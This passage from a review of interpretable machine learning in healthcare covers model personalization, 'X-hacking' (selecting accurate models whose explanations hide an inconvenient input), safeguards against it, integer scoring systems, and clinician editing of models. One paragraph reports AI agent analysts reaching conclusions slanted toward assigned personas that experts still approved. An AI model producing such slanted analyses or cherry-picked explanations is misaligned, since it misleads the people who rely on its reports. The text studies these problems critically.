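The paper also measures how far each person's ratings of a setting differ from a coin toss, on a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (always the same). The average was well above 0, but it would be for random answers too if people rated only a few models with each setting. With two ratings, for example, random answers would match half the time and average 0.5. The most convincing pattern is that almost everybody disliked models that forced only the wind speed curve to go in one direction. Opinions were split when the models did this for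 temperature as well, which is better evidence of real differences in taste than the average score.

The result for insight quality is more informative. The researchers treated the roughly 530 insights as independent, although each person wrote about five. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of personalization is about −0.3 to +0.15 points. In the worst case, where all of a person's insights get the same score, it widens to about −0.5 to +0.4. So a gain of even half a point out of 6 is unlikely, at least in this setting and by this measure.

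A gain might still appear with another measure or a harder task. Most insights only described the plots, for instance by noting that rentals were highest on Friday and Saturday, and a person can do that with any of the 92 models. The researchers also suggest that five inputs may be too few for the choice of model to matter, and that experienced managers may cope well with a model that does not suit them. They did not check whether different raters would score the insights the same way.

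The experiment also did not test the interaction bottleneck argument, because participants could not reject a model for a specific flaw or ask for a curve to rise. The bandit searched for models that people rated as helpful, and the control group's models came from the same well-behaved set. The clinic's psychiatrist wants to remove a tree that is wrong about patients, which differs from finding the plot that one person likes best.

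The study gives the clinic a reason not to assign each nurse their own tree. Equally accurate trees can disagree about individual patients, so a patient's risk label could depend on who was on duty. That would be a drawback, and there is no evidence yet of a benefit that would outweigh it. Having a panel choose one tree for everyone avoids this problem.

### Choosing a model for its story

People who can choose among good models can also choose one that supports a conclusion they already hold. In *X-Hacking* (2025, first released in 2024), Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues call this X-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish only those with significant results. A company might want to show that its drug is unrelated to a side effect, or a lender that its decisions do not depend on a protected characteristic. Either could train many models, keep those at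 least as accurate as some baseline, and look for one in which the drug or the protected characteristic hardly matters. It could then publish only that model. Each step would be defensible, and the reported accuracy would be real.

This works because inputs often overlap. Suppose the number of hospital stays and the number of days in hospital in the clinic's records always rise and fall together and are on the same scale. Models that add 1 × stays, 1 × days or half of each would make identical predictions, so the clinic could report that stays matter a great deal or not at all. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could shift importance between two overlapping inputs without losing accuracy, but this became harder as noise made the inputs less alike. If all inputs were independent, shifting importance would change the accuracy.

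To see how easy it is in practice, they ran an ordinary automated machine learning tool, which tries out many models and settings by itself, for an hour on each of 23 public data sets. The baseline was a random forest with default settings, and they measured the importance of inputs with SHAP. They then counted how many of the models that beat the baseline no longer had its most important input in their top three. This was true of none of these models on about a third of the data sets, and of almost all of them on a similar share. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a person's height.

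They also wrote a program that searches for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP value for a given input. On 15 of the 23 data sets, it found an accurate model with the top input outside the top three within an hour. It took less than six minutes on 14 of those, and seven seconds on diabetes data. In a longer test, they tried to minimize the importance of 92 inputs, with 12 hours for the leading inputs of each data set. For 20 of those inputs, neither the program nor a random search found a model accurate enough to defend. On most of the inputs, the program reached the random search's best result about three hours sooner, which the paper calls a threefold speed-up.

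Sharma and colleagues present no cases of anyone doing this on purpose outside the laboratory. Ganesh and colleagues point out that it can also happen by accident, when a team tunes its models to a single measure. AI agents have since made the search even easier. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas analyzed the same data and reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. A majority of independent human experts still approved 78% of the reports. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), a hint in the prompt shifted the agents' conclusions only modestly, but explicit or repeated encouragement could shift them a lot.

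An interpretable model removes part of the danger, because its printed form is what it computes. However, someone can still choose the model selectively. Mei's search for trees without age or sex uses the same procedure as X-hacking, and whether it misleads depends on what Mei claims afterwards. Mei can truthfully say that the chosen tree does not use age or sex, and that a tree can be accurate without them. It does not follow that age and sex are unrelated to reoffending, and 1,332 of the 1,365 trees use at least one of the two.

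### A benchmark of two automated tools

Some software may make this kind of selective choice easier than other software. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two popular tools for automated machine learning, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. They gave both tools two hours for each of four training runs per data set, and collected the models within tolerances from 1% to 25% of the best score. Their measure of the risk is

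> XHack = 1 − (the largest share of good models that agree on any one input being among the top k)

With ten good credit models and k = 3, XHack is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if income is among the top three inputs in eight of the models and no other input is in the top three more often.

With AutoGluon, XHack was close to 0 on most data sets at small tolerances. With H2O, it was clearly higher and varied more between data sets. It rose with the tolerance for both tools, so a team that accepts a looser tolerance has more explanations to choose from. The tools predicted about equally well, with the best models averaging an AUC of 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O, so predictive performance does not explain the difference in XHack.

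The paper concludes that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk, but the limitations it lists make this less certain. The researchers capped H2O at 20 models because it ran out of memory, while AutoGluon could build a larger pool. They also used one method to measure importance for all of AutoGluon's models but several for H2O's. If two methods rank the inputs differently, the models will seem to disagree even when they work alike.

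A low XHack score also doesn't guarantee that nobody can manipulate the explanation without losing performance, although the paper states that a score of 0 does. XHack is 0 as soon as all good models agree on one input, even if they disagree on others. In the credit example, all ten models could have income in their top three while only five had age there. A lender that wanted to play down age could then pick one of the other five. An auditor should therefore calculate the share for the input in dispute, which takes no more work.

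### Safeguards and their limits

The obvious protection is to fix the criteria before anyone sees the models. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends a lightweight two-step protocol and reports that choosing what to specify gets easier with practice. Sharma and colleagues also see value in registered plans, provided they cover the whole range of models and settings the software will search.

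This fits awkwardly with letting users choose, since the main argument for doing so is that people discover their criteria by looking at models. The clinic can still settle some things first, such as the tolerance, who will choose, and what counts as a good reason to reject a tree. For example, the panel could reject a tree because it shows risk falling after a hospital stay, but not because it makes their ward look bad. The clinic can then record each filter the panel applies, with the reason and the number of trees before and after. TimberTrek's comments are a start, though they document only the trees that people keep. Outsiders can use such a log to see how the panel made its choice, though it does not prevent a biased one.

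Another safeguard is to report the whole set along with the chosen model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with access to the data could train many models, plot how important the disputed input is in each, and check where the published model falls. A value at the extreme end would be suspicious. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) extends this to empirical research in general, using AI agents to run every defensible version of an analysis. With a complete list of trees, the clinic could provide this safeguard simply by reporting how many of them use each input.

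Such counts depend on how the team built the set. If it cuts age into ten yes-or-no questions and prior crime into two, there are more ways to write a tree that uses age, so the share of such trees will probably rise even if the data stay the same. The tolerance and the leaf penalty also affect the counts. A reviewer who trains different kinds of model than the original team did may also get an unrepresentative picture. A long list of models also needs explanation. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm readers and hide real effects, and that AI-made collections of analyses could give researchers more results to pick from.

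Publishing the code for the chosen model is not enough. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a result can be fully reproducible even if its authors tried many other settings without reporting them. The paper also finds that detecting cherry-picking is infeasible in almost all realistic cases when outsiders can see only the explanations.

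People who browse hundreds of trees and see their test scores may pick one that scored well by chance. Jin found that some trees from the good sets for the FICO and COMPAS data did much worse on test data than in training. The clinic should therefore keep some patients' records out of the browsing tool and use them only once, to test the tree the panel has chosen.

A deliberately chosen model can pass this test easily, because whoever chose it required it to be accurate. If the number of hospital stays and the number of days in hospital are correlated in the old records, they will also be correlated in new records from the same clinic, and a tree that uses only one of them will keep its accuracy. Records from a second hospital are a harder test. If that hospital discharges patients sooner, the two inputs may no longer be correlated, and only the model that relies on the right one will still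 predict well.

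## Designing inputs, concepts and constraints with experts

Experts who design a model choose its inputs, concepts and constraints before or during fitting. When users instead select among fitted models, someone else has already made these choices. Experts can decide which inputs the model may use, how to group raw data into concepts, whether an input may only raise or only lower the predicted risk, how many terms the model may have, and whether its points must be whole numbers. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that meets these requirements.

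Experts could also set the points themselves, as doctors have for many of their scores. CHADS₂, for example, predicts strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its creators gave 2 points for an earlier stroke and 1 for each of four other risk factors, because an earlier stroke raises the risk about as much as two of the others. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, warn that nobody optimized such scores for accuracy. They report that CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a later attempt to improve on CHADS₂, predicts worse. They also object to fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights, as the creators of one intensive care score did, because rounding the best unrounded model may not produce the best whole-number one.

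### Writing requirements as constraints

Their alternative is the supersparse linear integer model (SLIM), a scoring system that an algorithm fits directly in whole numbers:

> minimize (share of training cases the score gets wrong) + C × (number of inputs with nonzero points) + ε × (total size of the points)
>
> subject to λ in L

Here λ is the list of points, one per input, and L is the set of lists that the experts allow. As with the penalty on leaves described earlier, C is the minimum gain in training accuracy that justifies including an input. The constant ε is so small that it only breaks ties. Giving two inputs 1 point each can produce the same predictions as giving them 2 points each, and ε makes the algorithm choose the smaller numbers.

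Ustun and Rudin (2014) show in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* how to translate experts' requirements into constraints on λ. In the table, λ with a name is the number of points for that input, and α is 1 if the input has nonzero points and 0 otherwise.

| What the experts want | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Whole-number points from −20 to 20 | Each λ is in {−20, −19, …, 20} |
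| Hypertension never lowers the score | λ(hypertension) ≥ 0 |
| At most 10 inputs | Sum of all α ≤ 10 |
| Not both "male" and "female" | α(male) + α(female) ≤ 1 |
| Heart attack and hypertension only if stroke is included too | α(heart attack) + α(hypertension) ≤ 2 × α(stroke) |
| At most 20% of healthy patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged / all healthy patients ≤ 0.20 |

These constraints are all absolute, but experts can also have preferences that they would give up for enough accuracy. These preferences go into the penalty. If the clinic would rather use a diagnosis from the records than a long questionnaire, it can add an extra penalty of 0.02 for using the questionnaire. The algorithm then selects the questionnaire over the diagnosis only if it improves accuracy by at least two percentage points more. If 5% of patients have no value for an input and the team has filled the gaps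 with estimates, it can likewise require an additional five percentage points of accuracy before the model uses that input.

For the people who add up a score, the number of questions they must answer sometimes matters more than the number of terms. A score might have one term for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 25 and another for a BMI of at least 40, but a nurse only needs to look up the BMI once. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) therefore limits the number of questions. Experts can also ask for one point per item, a stricter constraint than whole-number points, which turns the score into a checklist. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that build such checklists. In its tests, the share of patients with the outcome rose almost steadily with the total. Clinicians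 expect this of a score and should check for it.

Finding the best whole-number score is a hard search problem, and early methods could take hours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews the progress since then. A 2019 method produces probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 2022 method is faster and explores a varied set of nearly optimal scores, so a team could then select among them. A 2024 method chooses the points together with cutoffs such as "60 or older", which somebody otherwise has to set beforehand.

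### A sign constraint that changes the model

A model can be easy to understand but not believable, like the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly", an example that Ustun and colleagues borrow. Linear models often contain implausible effects because their inputs depend on one another, and experts who spot such an effect may reject the whole model.

Suppose the clinic wants to predict relapse from two inputs, anxiety and a hospital stay in the past year. These are invented numbers for 100 patients:

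| Anxiety | Hospital stay | Relapsed | Did not relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 35 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 12 |

With no constraint on the signs, the most accurate score gives +1 for anxiety and −1 for a hospital stay, and predicts relapse when the total is 1. Only patients with anxiety and no hospital stay reach that total. The score misclassifies 5 + 5 + 3 + 8 = 21 patients.

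A psychiatrist objects that patients who needed a hospital stay are usually more ill, so a stay should never lower the score. The team adds the constraint λ(stay) ≥ 0 and fits again. The best score now gives +1 for anxiety and 0 for a stay. It predicts relapse for the 20 patients with both, which is wrong for 12 of them instead of 8, so the total rises by four to 25 errors in 100 patients. The constraint has removed the stay from the model but has not made it count as a risk factor, because giving it +1 as well would lead to 34 errors.

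Whether the constraint is a good idea depends on why patients with a hospital stay relapsed less often. Perhaps the hospital arranged close follow-up for them, as hospitals gave the asthma patients in the pneumonia data more treatment. A clinic that used the first score to decide who gets follow-up might then withdraw follow-up from the patients it was helping. If instead the treatment during the stay has a lasting benefit, the constraint discards real information. These four rows fit either explanation, so the clinic needs someone who knows how it treats its patients.

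### A sleep apnea score built to doctors' requirements

Ustun and Rudin tried the approach with doctors at the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital. They had records of 1,922 patients with 112 yes-or-no inputs, and 76.9% of the patients had sleep apnea or a related disorder. The doctors set three requirements. The score had to detect as many cases as possible while flagging at most 20% of the healthy patients, it could use at most ten inputs, and it had to respect known risk factors. The resulting score predicts apnea if the total is above 19:

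| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 18 |
| BMI 25 or over | 10 |
| BMI 40 or over | 10 more |
| Snoring | 8 |
| Hypertension | 6 |
| Bronchitis | 4 |
| Cataplexy (sudden muscle weakness) | 2 |
| Dozes off while watching TV | 2 |
| Retired | 2 |
| Female | −8 |

A 45-year-old man with a BMI of 30 who snores and has hypertension gets 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 points, so the score predicts apnea. A woman with the same answers gets 16, so the score does not predict apnea. The doctors said whole numbers helped them see how each input related to the outcome and made it easy to try the score on hypothetical patients. Because all the points are even, halving them and lowering the cutoff to 9 could make the score even easier to use and would give the same predictions.

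The researchers compared nine methods, and only SLIM and the lasso, a standard method for fitting linear models with few inputs, met all three requirements. The lasso required trying 39,000 combinations of settings, of which 12.8% were acceptable, while SLIM required only one. On held-out patients, SLIM detected 61.7% of cases and the lasso 47.5%.

Part of that advantage comes from flagging more people. SLIM flagged 25.1% of healthy held-out patients and the lasso 11.7%. SLIM averaged 19.9% in training, within the doctors' 20% limit, but exceeded that limit on new patients. With about 440 healthy patients in the data, chance alone is unlikely to explain an excess of five percentage points. An algorithm can guarantee a limit on errors only for the cases it was fitted to, whereas limits on coefficient signs and on the number of inputs also hold for new cases. A team that needs at most 20% in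 practice should set a stricter limit in training and check the rate on held-out cases.

### Constraints on a score already in use

Hospitals often want to improve a score that their staff already know. In *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) refitted the score that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals use to judge a patient's risk of falling. They kept its items and its cutoffs (below 6 is low risk, above 13 is high) so that the hospitals would not have to rewrite their procedures. Each item had to be worth a whole number of points from 0 to 13. Points had to follow the natural order of items that had one, so two high-risk drugs could not score lower than one. On the training data, the new score could not make more errors of any kind than the old one.

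On held-out patients, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.94. The new score correctly put 42 of 88 high-risk patients in the top category, compared with 26 for the old one. It also classified 84% of low-risk patients correctly, up from 71%. Some of the points changed a lot:

| Item | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Altered awareness | 1 | 13 |
| Impulsive behavior | 2 | 12 |
| Needs help to move | 2 | 7 |
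| Fall in the past 6 months | 5 | 1 |
| One high-risk drug | 3 | 2 |
| Two or more high-risk drugs | 5 | 2 |
| Three or more pieces of care equipment | 3 | 0 |

The new score meets every constraint, but a nurse might still find it odd. A recent fall now counts for almost nothing. Two high-risk drugs count the same as one, because the constraint only prevented two from counting for less than one. Altered awareness alone brings a patient to 13 points, so any other item that adds points makes them high risk.

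The choice of training patients may explain some of this. The researchers labeled patients as high risk if they fell, and as low risk if they neither fell nor received intensive prevention such as a bed alarm. They reasonably left out the 38,643 patients who received such prevention and did not fall, because nobody knows what would have happened to them without it. But if nurses gave nearly all patients with altered awareness a bed alarm, this exclusion would have removed most of those who did not fall, leaving mostly patients who fell. Altered awareness would then look more dangerous than it is. The test results would also look too good, since the researchers chose the test patients in the same way.

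Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also describe a constraint that limits how far each item's points may move from their old value, but they did not use it for this score. With a limit of 3 points, altered awareness could have been worth at most 4 points. Experts can only write constraints against problems they have thought of, so they will usually also need to look at the fitted model and revise it.

### Building concepts one code at a time

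All these constraints require inputs that already mean something to the experts. With health records, the team first has to turn detailed codes into concepts such as "has anxiety", using lists of codes like the one described earlier. A clinician can easily name one or two codes for anxiety but will struggle to name every relevant drug and diagnosis. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, the clinician supplies the first code and an algorithm suggests the rest.

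The model has two stages:

> cⱼ = 1 if A₁ⱼx₁ + A₂ⱼx₂ + … + A_Dⱼx_D ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise
>
> ŷ = σ(W₁c₁ + W₂c₂ + … + W_Cc_C + b)

In the first equation, xᵢ is the number of times code i appears in the patient's record, D is the number of codes, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if code i is on the list for concept j and 0 otherwise. As before, a concept applies if the record contains at least one code from its list. In the second equation, each of the C concepts has a weight W, b is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns the total into a probability ŷ. People can read both stages, whereas concept bottleneck networks use a neural network to recognize each concept.

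The lists grow as follows:

1. The expert seeds each concept with one code.
2. The algorithm takes one concept and tries adding each code it has not yet asked about. It calculates how accurate the model would be with that code, leaving the weights as they are, and keeps the best 5% of codes.
3. From these it proposes the code that the expert is most likely to accept. It assumes that experts treat similar codes alike, and counts two codes as similar if they tend to appear in the same patients' records.
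4. The expert accepts or rejects the proposal. If they accept, the algorithm adds the code to the list and refits the weights. It remembers the answer in either case.
5. After a fixed number of proposals, it moves on to the next concept. It stops asking earlier if no remaining code would improve the predictions.

For example, suppose the model has two concepts, anxiety with a weight of 0.6 and hospital visits with a weight of 0.8, and a constant of −0.5. The psychiatrist started the anxiety list with the code for generalized anxiety, and has since accepted clonazepam and rejected trazodone, a drug that doctors often prescribe for sleep. The model is 58.0% accurate. Adding "other insomnia" to the anxiety list would raise this to 58.9%, and adding lorazepam would raise it to 58.6%. Both additions are among the best 5%. But lorazepam tends to appear in the same records as clonazepam, and "other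 insomnia" in the same records as trazodone, so the algorithm proposes lorazepam.

The psychiatrist agrees to add lorazepam to the anxiety list. For a patient whose record contains lorazepam but no other code from either list, both concepts were previously 0 and the predicted probability was σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Now anxiety is 1 and the probability is σ(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.52, so the prediction changes from no to yes. The algorithm then refits the weights to all the patients, which will probably change the anxiety weight of 0.6.

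Ranking codes by accuracy alone would have meant proposing "other insomnia", which the psychiatrist would have rejected. Ranking them by likely acceptance alone finds codes closely related to the accepted ones but misses unrelated codes that also belong. Lage and Doshi-Velez built an artificial example with both problems. After four proposals per concept, concept accuracy was 0.994 when ranking by both criteria, 0.978 with accuracy alone and 0.892 with likely acceptance alone.

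### Results with a simulated expert

They then tested the method on two real data sets. The first contained Yelp reviews of 7,496 restaurants, and the task was to predict from 1,228 words whether a restaurant's average rating was good or bad. The concepts were mentions of service, pleasant ambiance and pleasant food texture. The second contained records of 9,802 patients with depression, and the task was to predict from 989 codes whether a patient would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. The concepts were anxiety, addiction, hospital visits and being female. Both data sets had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing would be right half the time.

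No real expert took part in these tests. The first author wrote a list of the right words or codes for each concept, after discussions with a psychiatrist in the medical case, and a program accepted every proposal on the list and rejected all others. The results are averages over 25 sets of seeds, with ten proposals per concept:

| Method | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: concept accuracy | Psychiatric: accuracy | Psychiatric: concept accuracy |
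|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and Doshi-Velez | 0.780 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 0.778 |
| Expert labels whole cases | 0.753 | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.598 |
| Topic model with expert-approved words | 0.811 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.696 | – | 0.588 | – |
| Small neural network | 0.909 | – | 0.635 | – |
| Random forest | 0.935 | – | 0.670 | – |

The method's clearest advantage is its concept accuracy, which was higher than that of the other two concept-based methods by about 0.1 on Yelp and at least 0.13 on the psychiatric data. The topic model predicted restaurant ratings better, but one of its leading words for food texture was "vegas", so a reader who relied on that concept's name would misunderstand the model.

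The values of 0.707 and 0.778 are harder to interpret than the differences between methods. If a concept applies to 20% of patients, a model that never applies it has a concept accuracy of 0.8. The errors also probably run in one direction. The simulated expert never approved a wrong code, so the model should rarely see a concept where there is none, but it misses patients whose only relevant codes are not yet on the list. The full list for "female" had 70 codes, and one seed plus ten proposals can cover at most 11 of them. (The researchers had removed the patients' recorded gender to create this test. A real clinic would simply use it.)

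The advantage over sparse regression is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers limited the regression to about as many inputs as there were concepts, or three or four single words or codes. Lage and Doshi-Velez had allowed the regression more inputs in an earlier workshop paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* (2020), which used a slightly different version of the method. There, a regression with 27 words reached 0.764 on Yelp, against 0.756 for the concept model, and one with 61 codes reached 0.641 on the psychiatric data, against 0.604. The case for these concepts therefore depends on whether they are easier to understand than dozens of raw codes, which neither paper measured.

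### Why the black boxes were more accurate

The random forest was 0.155 more accurate than the concept model on Yelp and 0.064 more accurate on the psychiatric data. One reason is that the concept model discards a lot of information. With three yes-or-no concepts, it can distinguish only eight kinds of restaurant, and it treats one mention of a waiter the same as fifty.

But the small number of concepts cannot be the whole explanation. The neural network in the table had one hidden layer with as many units as there were concepts, so on Yelp it also had to pass everything through three quantities, and it reached 0.909. Its units, however, could take any value between 0 and 1 and combine any words in any proportion. The word "garbage" was in the Yelp data and is presumably a strong predictor of a restaurant's rating, but the concept model could not use it because it belongs to none of the three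 concepts. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest more flexible definitions, or starting from concepts that are more predictive as well as familiar. A clinic could look for such concepts by asking its psychiatrists for ten candidates and checking which ones help before asking them to work on the lists.

Making a concept more predictive can also move it away from what people mean by it. When the researchers added words from their own lists at random, accuracy on Yelp stayed below that of their method no matter how many they added. They conclude that some words that belong to a concept make predictions worse, and that their algorithm avoids proposing them. The finished list therefore contains only the part of the concept that predicts ratings. In the clinic, "has anxiety" might come to mean "has one of the anxiety codes that predict antipsychotics". The psychiatrist would have approved every code on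 the list but might never notice which ones were missing.

### An interview with a psychiatrist

The workshop paper reports the one test with a real expert, who can hesitate or change their mind, unlike a program that checks a list. In an interview, a practicing psychiatrist used the tool to build three concepts: insomnia, anxiety and overweight. The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous". Some suggestions were irrelevant, such as a skin discoloration code for insomnia, but the psychiatrist expected the system to explore and did not mind. Later suggestions made more sense, including lorazepam after clonazepam.

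The difficult codes were those that accompany a concept without being part of it, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety and type 2 diabetes for overweight. The finished list for overweight includes two codes for type 2 diabetes, a diabetes drug and a blood glucose test. A thin patient with diabetes could therefore count as overweight, even though an expert approved every item. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the program's list defined the right answer.

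One interview also cannot show how often experts would disagree. The clinic could find out with little effort by giving two psychiatrists the same proposals separately and comparing their answers. For codes on which they differ, it could check a few patients' records to see whether the concept applies. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately people can give this kind of feedback. In more recent work, language models propose the concepts and a clinical team guides them, but the team must still judge what each concept includes.

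## Reviewing and revising a model with experts

Experts can set constraints before a model is fitted, and they can also examine the fitted model and have any part they object to changed. The classic example is the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, in which asthma appears to lower a patient's risk of death.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace the problem to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which generated readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account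 of the project, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so patients with asthma had probably gone straight to hospital. Many went directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The researchers noticed the strange rule, and the doctors explained it. Without that explanation, nobody would have known what to do about the rule. It is accurate for patients who get the usual care, but using it to decide who should get that care would be dangerous.

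The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing about asthma. The project could have corrected that, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned, so it used logistic regression instead. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with a few interactions to data on 14,199 of these patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original project had missed both effects. The researchers suspect that these have the same cause as the asthma effect, and would investigate before editing either curve.

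### Repairing the asthma effect

Caruana and colleagues say the team can remove the asthma effect by setting it to zero, or experts can redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's other inputs give a score of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and asthma adds −0.5 (an invented number). The original model predicts a risk of 6.3%. Setting the asthma effect to zero raises the prediction to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the prediction to 15.4%. Removing a curve doesn't push predictions up or down overall, because each curve in their model averages zero over the training patients.

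Editing the fitted curve for asthma leaves the model's other curves unchanged. Caruana and colleagues point out that removing an input and retraining, by contrast, changes the curves for correlated inputs. If a team deleted asthma from the data, for example, wheezing could take over part of the apparent protection, and a doctor would be less likely to recognize it there.

Neither repair comes from the data. Setting the effect of asthma to zero is cautious, but it treats asthma as irrelevant when the doctors believed it was dangerous. Measuring the true effect would require withholding treatment from people with asthma, and Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that collecting such data would be unethical. The size of any positive effect would therefore be the doctors' estimate, and the team should label it as one.

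### Editing curves with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit a GAM's curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and chooses an operation, such as deleting an effect, drawing a straight line between two points, or leveling a stretch to match its neighbor. Another operation forces the selected part to only rise or only fall while changing it as little as possible. After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients and for those in the selected range. It also keeps a history of the edits, where users can record the reason for each edit and undo any of them.

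A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from the records of 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865. The physician smoothed out a peak at 96°F in the model's curve for body temperature, because there is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be at higher risk than one at 95°F. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down before they treat for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that the model would underestimate how sick these children are.

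The choice of edit can matter as much as the decision to edit. The predicted risk went up and down as the breathing rate rose above normal. The physician required the curve never to fall in this range, which removed the dips but kept a plateau at moderately high rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would also have removed the dips, but it would have erased the plateau.

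The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. They raised the risk for these patients to the level of slightly younger ones. Accuracy on the tool's sample of 5,000 patients fell by only 0.0004, but only 28 of those patients were in the edited range, most of them women, who tend to live longer. The edit made the model wrong about two more patients, or 7% of those affected. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor check on an edit to a rare group.

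The team cannot judge whether an edit is right even from the model's accuracy within the group. If treatment saved the patients with asthma, removing asthma's protective effect from the model will make it fit their records less well, as intended. An edit based on a doctor's mistaken belief would also reduce the fit. To tell a correct edit from a mistaken one, the team needs other evidence, such as records of who received intensive care.

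### Asking clinicians to rate rules

GAM Changer relies on someone noticing a suspicious curve. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) looks for problems more systematically by asking clinicians to rate every rule in a model and comparing their ratings with the data.

Gennatas and colleagues start with RuleFit, a method from 2008. As *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains, RuleFit trains many small decision trees, turns each path into an if-then rule, and then fits a regression that weights the useful rules and drops the others. They used it to predict death in hospital from 17 inputs for 24,508 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital, and it kept 126 rules.

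Fifteen clinicians then read a description of the patients each rule covers, such as a range of ages and heart rates. They rated these patients' risk relative to the average patient on a five-point scale. They did not see the actual death rates, so the data could not influence their answers. Rating all 126 rules took 41 minutes on average. The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate, then investigated the rules whose two ranks differed most.

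Some of these gaps exposed faults in the data. Clinicians expected patients with a very low coma score, who barely respond, to be in great danger, but the data showed a lower risk. The data set gave the lowest possible score to every patient on a breathing tube because nobody could assess their responses. Those patients had a death rate of 19%, compared with 28% for patients with a low score and no tube. Another gap involved a measure of blood oxygen that was missing for 54% of patients, most of whom had no tube. The researchers had replaced the missing values with the average, so a value away from the average partly indicated that the patient had a tube. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning System via Model Interpretability* (Chen, 2023) also lists badly filled-in values and hidden confounding among the flaws that interpretable models can reveal.

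Other gaps were due to the clinicians' mistakes. They overestimated the danger of old age in patients who were otherwise fairly stable, and underestimated the danger of high levels of urea or bilirubin in the blood, both known risk factors. A large gap therefore shows only that the clinicians and the data disagree. Gennatas and colleagues had to go back to a newer version of the database, which let them work out who had a breathing tube, before they could tell which was wrong.

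### Using the ratings to change the model

The ratings can also enter the fitting itself. One version of the method solves this problem:

> minimize (prediction error) + λ × sum over all rules of (gap / spread) × |weight|

The gap is the difference between a rule's two ranks, and the spread is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. The constant λ determines how much the clinicians' ratings count relative to the data. If a rule has a gap of 40 and a spread of 0.5, each unit of weight adds a penalty of 80λ. If the clinicians disagree more and the spread is 1, the penalty is 40λ. A simpler version drops every rule whose gap is above a cutoff.

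With the simpler version, dropping rules reduced the AUC on held-out patients from the original data. The researchers then tested the models on the same patients after the database's maintainers recoded some of the inputs, and on new patients from the following four years. On both, dropping the rules with the largest gaps improved the AUC, but keeping only the 53 rules with the smallest gaps made it worse. On the recoded data, models without the disputed rules also reached their best performance with about 400 training patients instead of 800.

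This is good evidence that some of the disputed rules depended on quirks of the original data. It does not show that the clinicians were right about each one, because the method treats the urea rules the same way as the breathing-tube rules. A team that finds the clinicians were mistaken about a rule should keep it.

The study also shows that a good cutoff existed, but choosing one in advance is harder. Gennatas and colleagues warn that if a team chooses λ using held-out patients from the same source, λ will end up at zero given enough data, and the clinicians' answers will have no effect. To choose λ properly, the team needs a separate data set, ideally from another hospital.

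### Four rounds on children's head injuries

In the methods above, experts judge a model that is already finished, or almost. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, instead let experts change how the next model is built. In their method, HACHI, an AI agent builds a small model from doctors' and nurses' notes, a team reviews it and changes the instructions, and the agent starts again. Within each round, the agent works as follows:

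1. A language model lists key phrases from each patient's notes, and a regression finds the phrases most associated with the outcome.
2. Using these phrases and its general knowledge, the language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note mentions a headache.
3. It answers each question for every patient, and a program fits a logistic regression to the answers.
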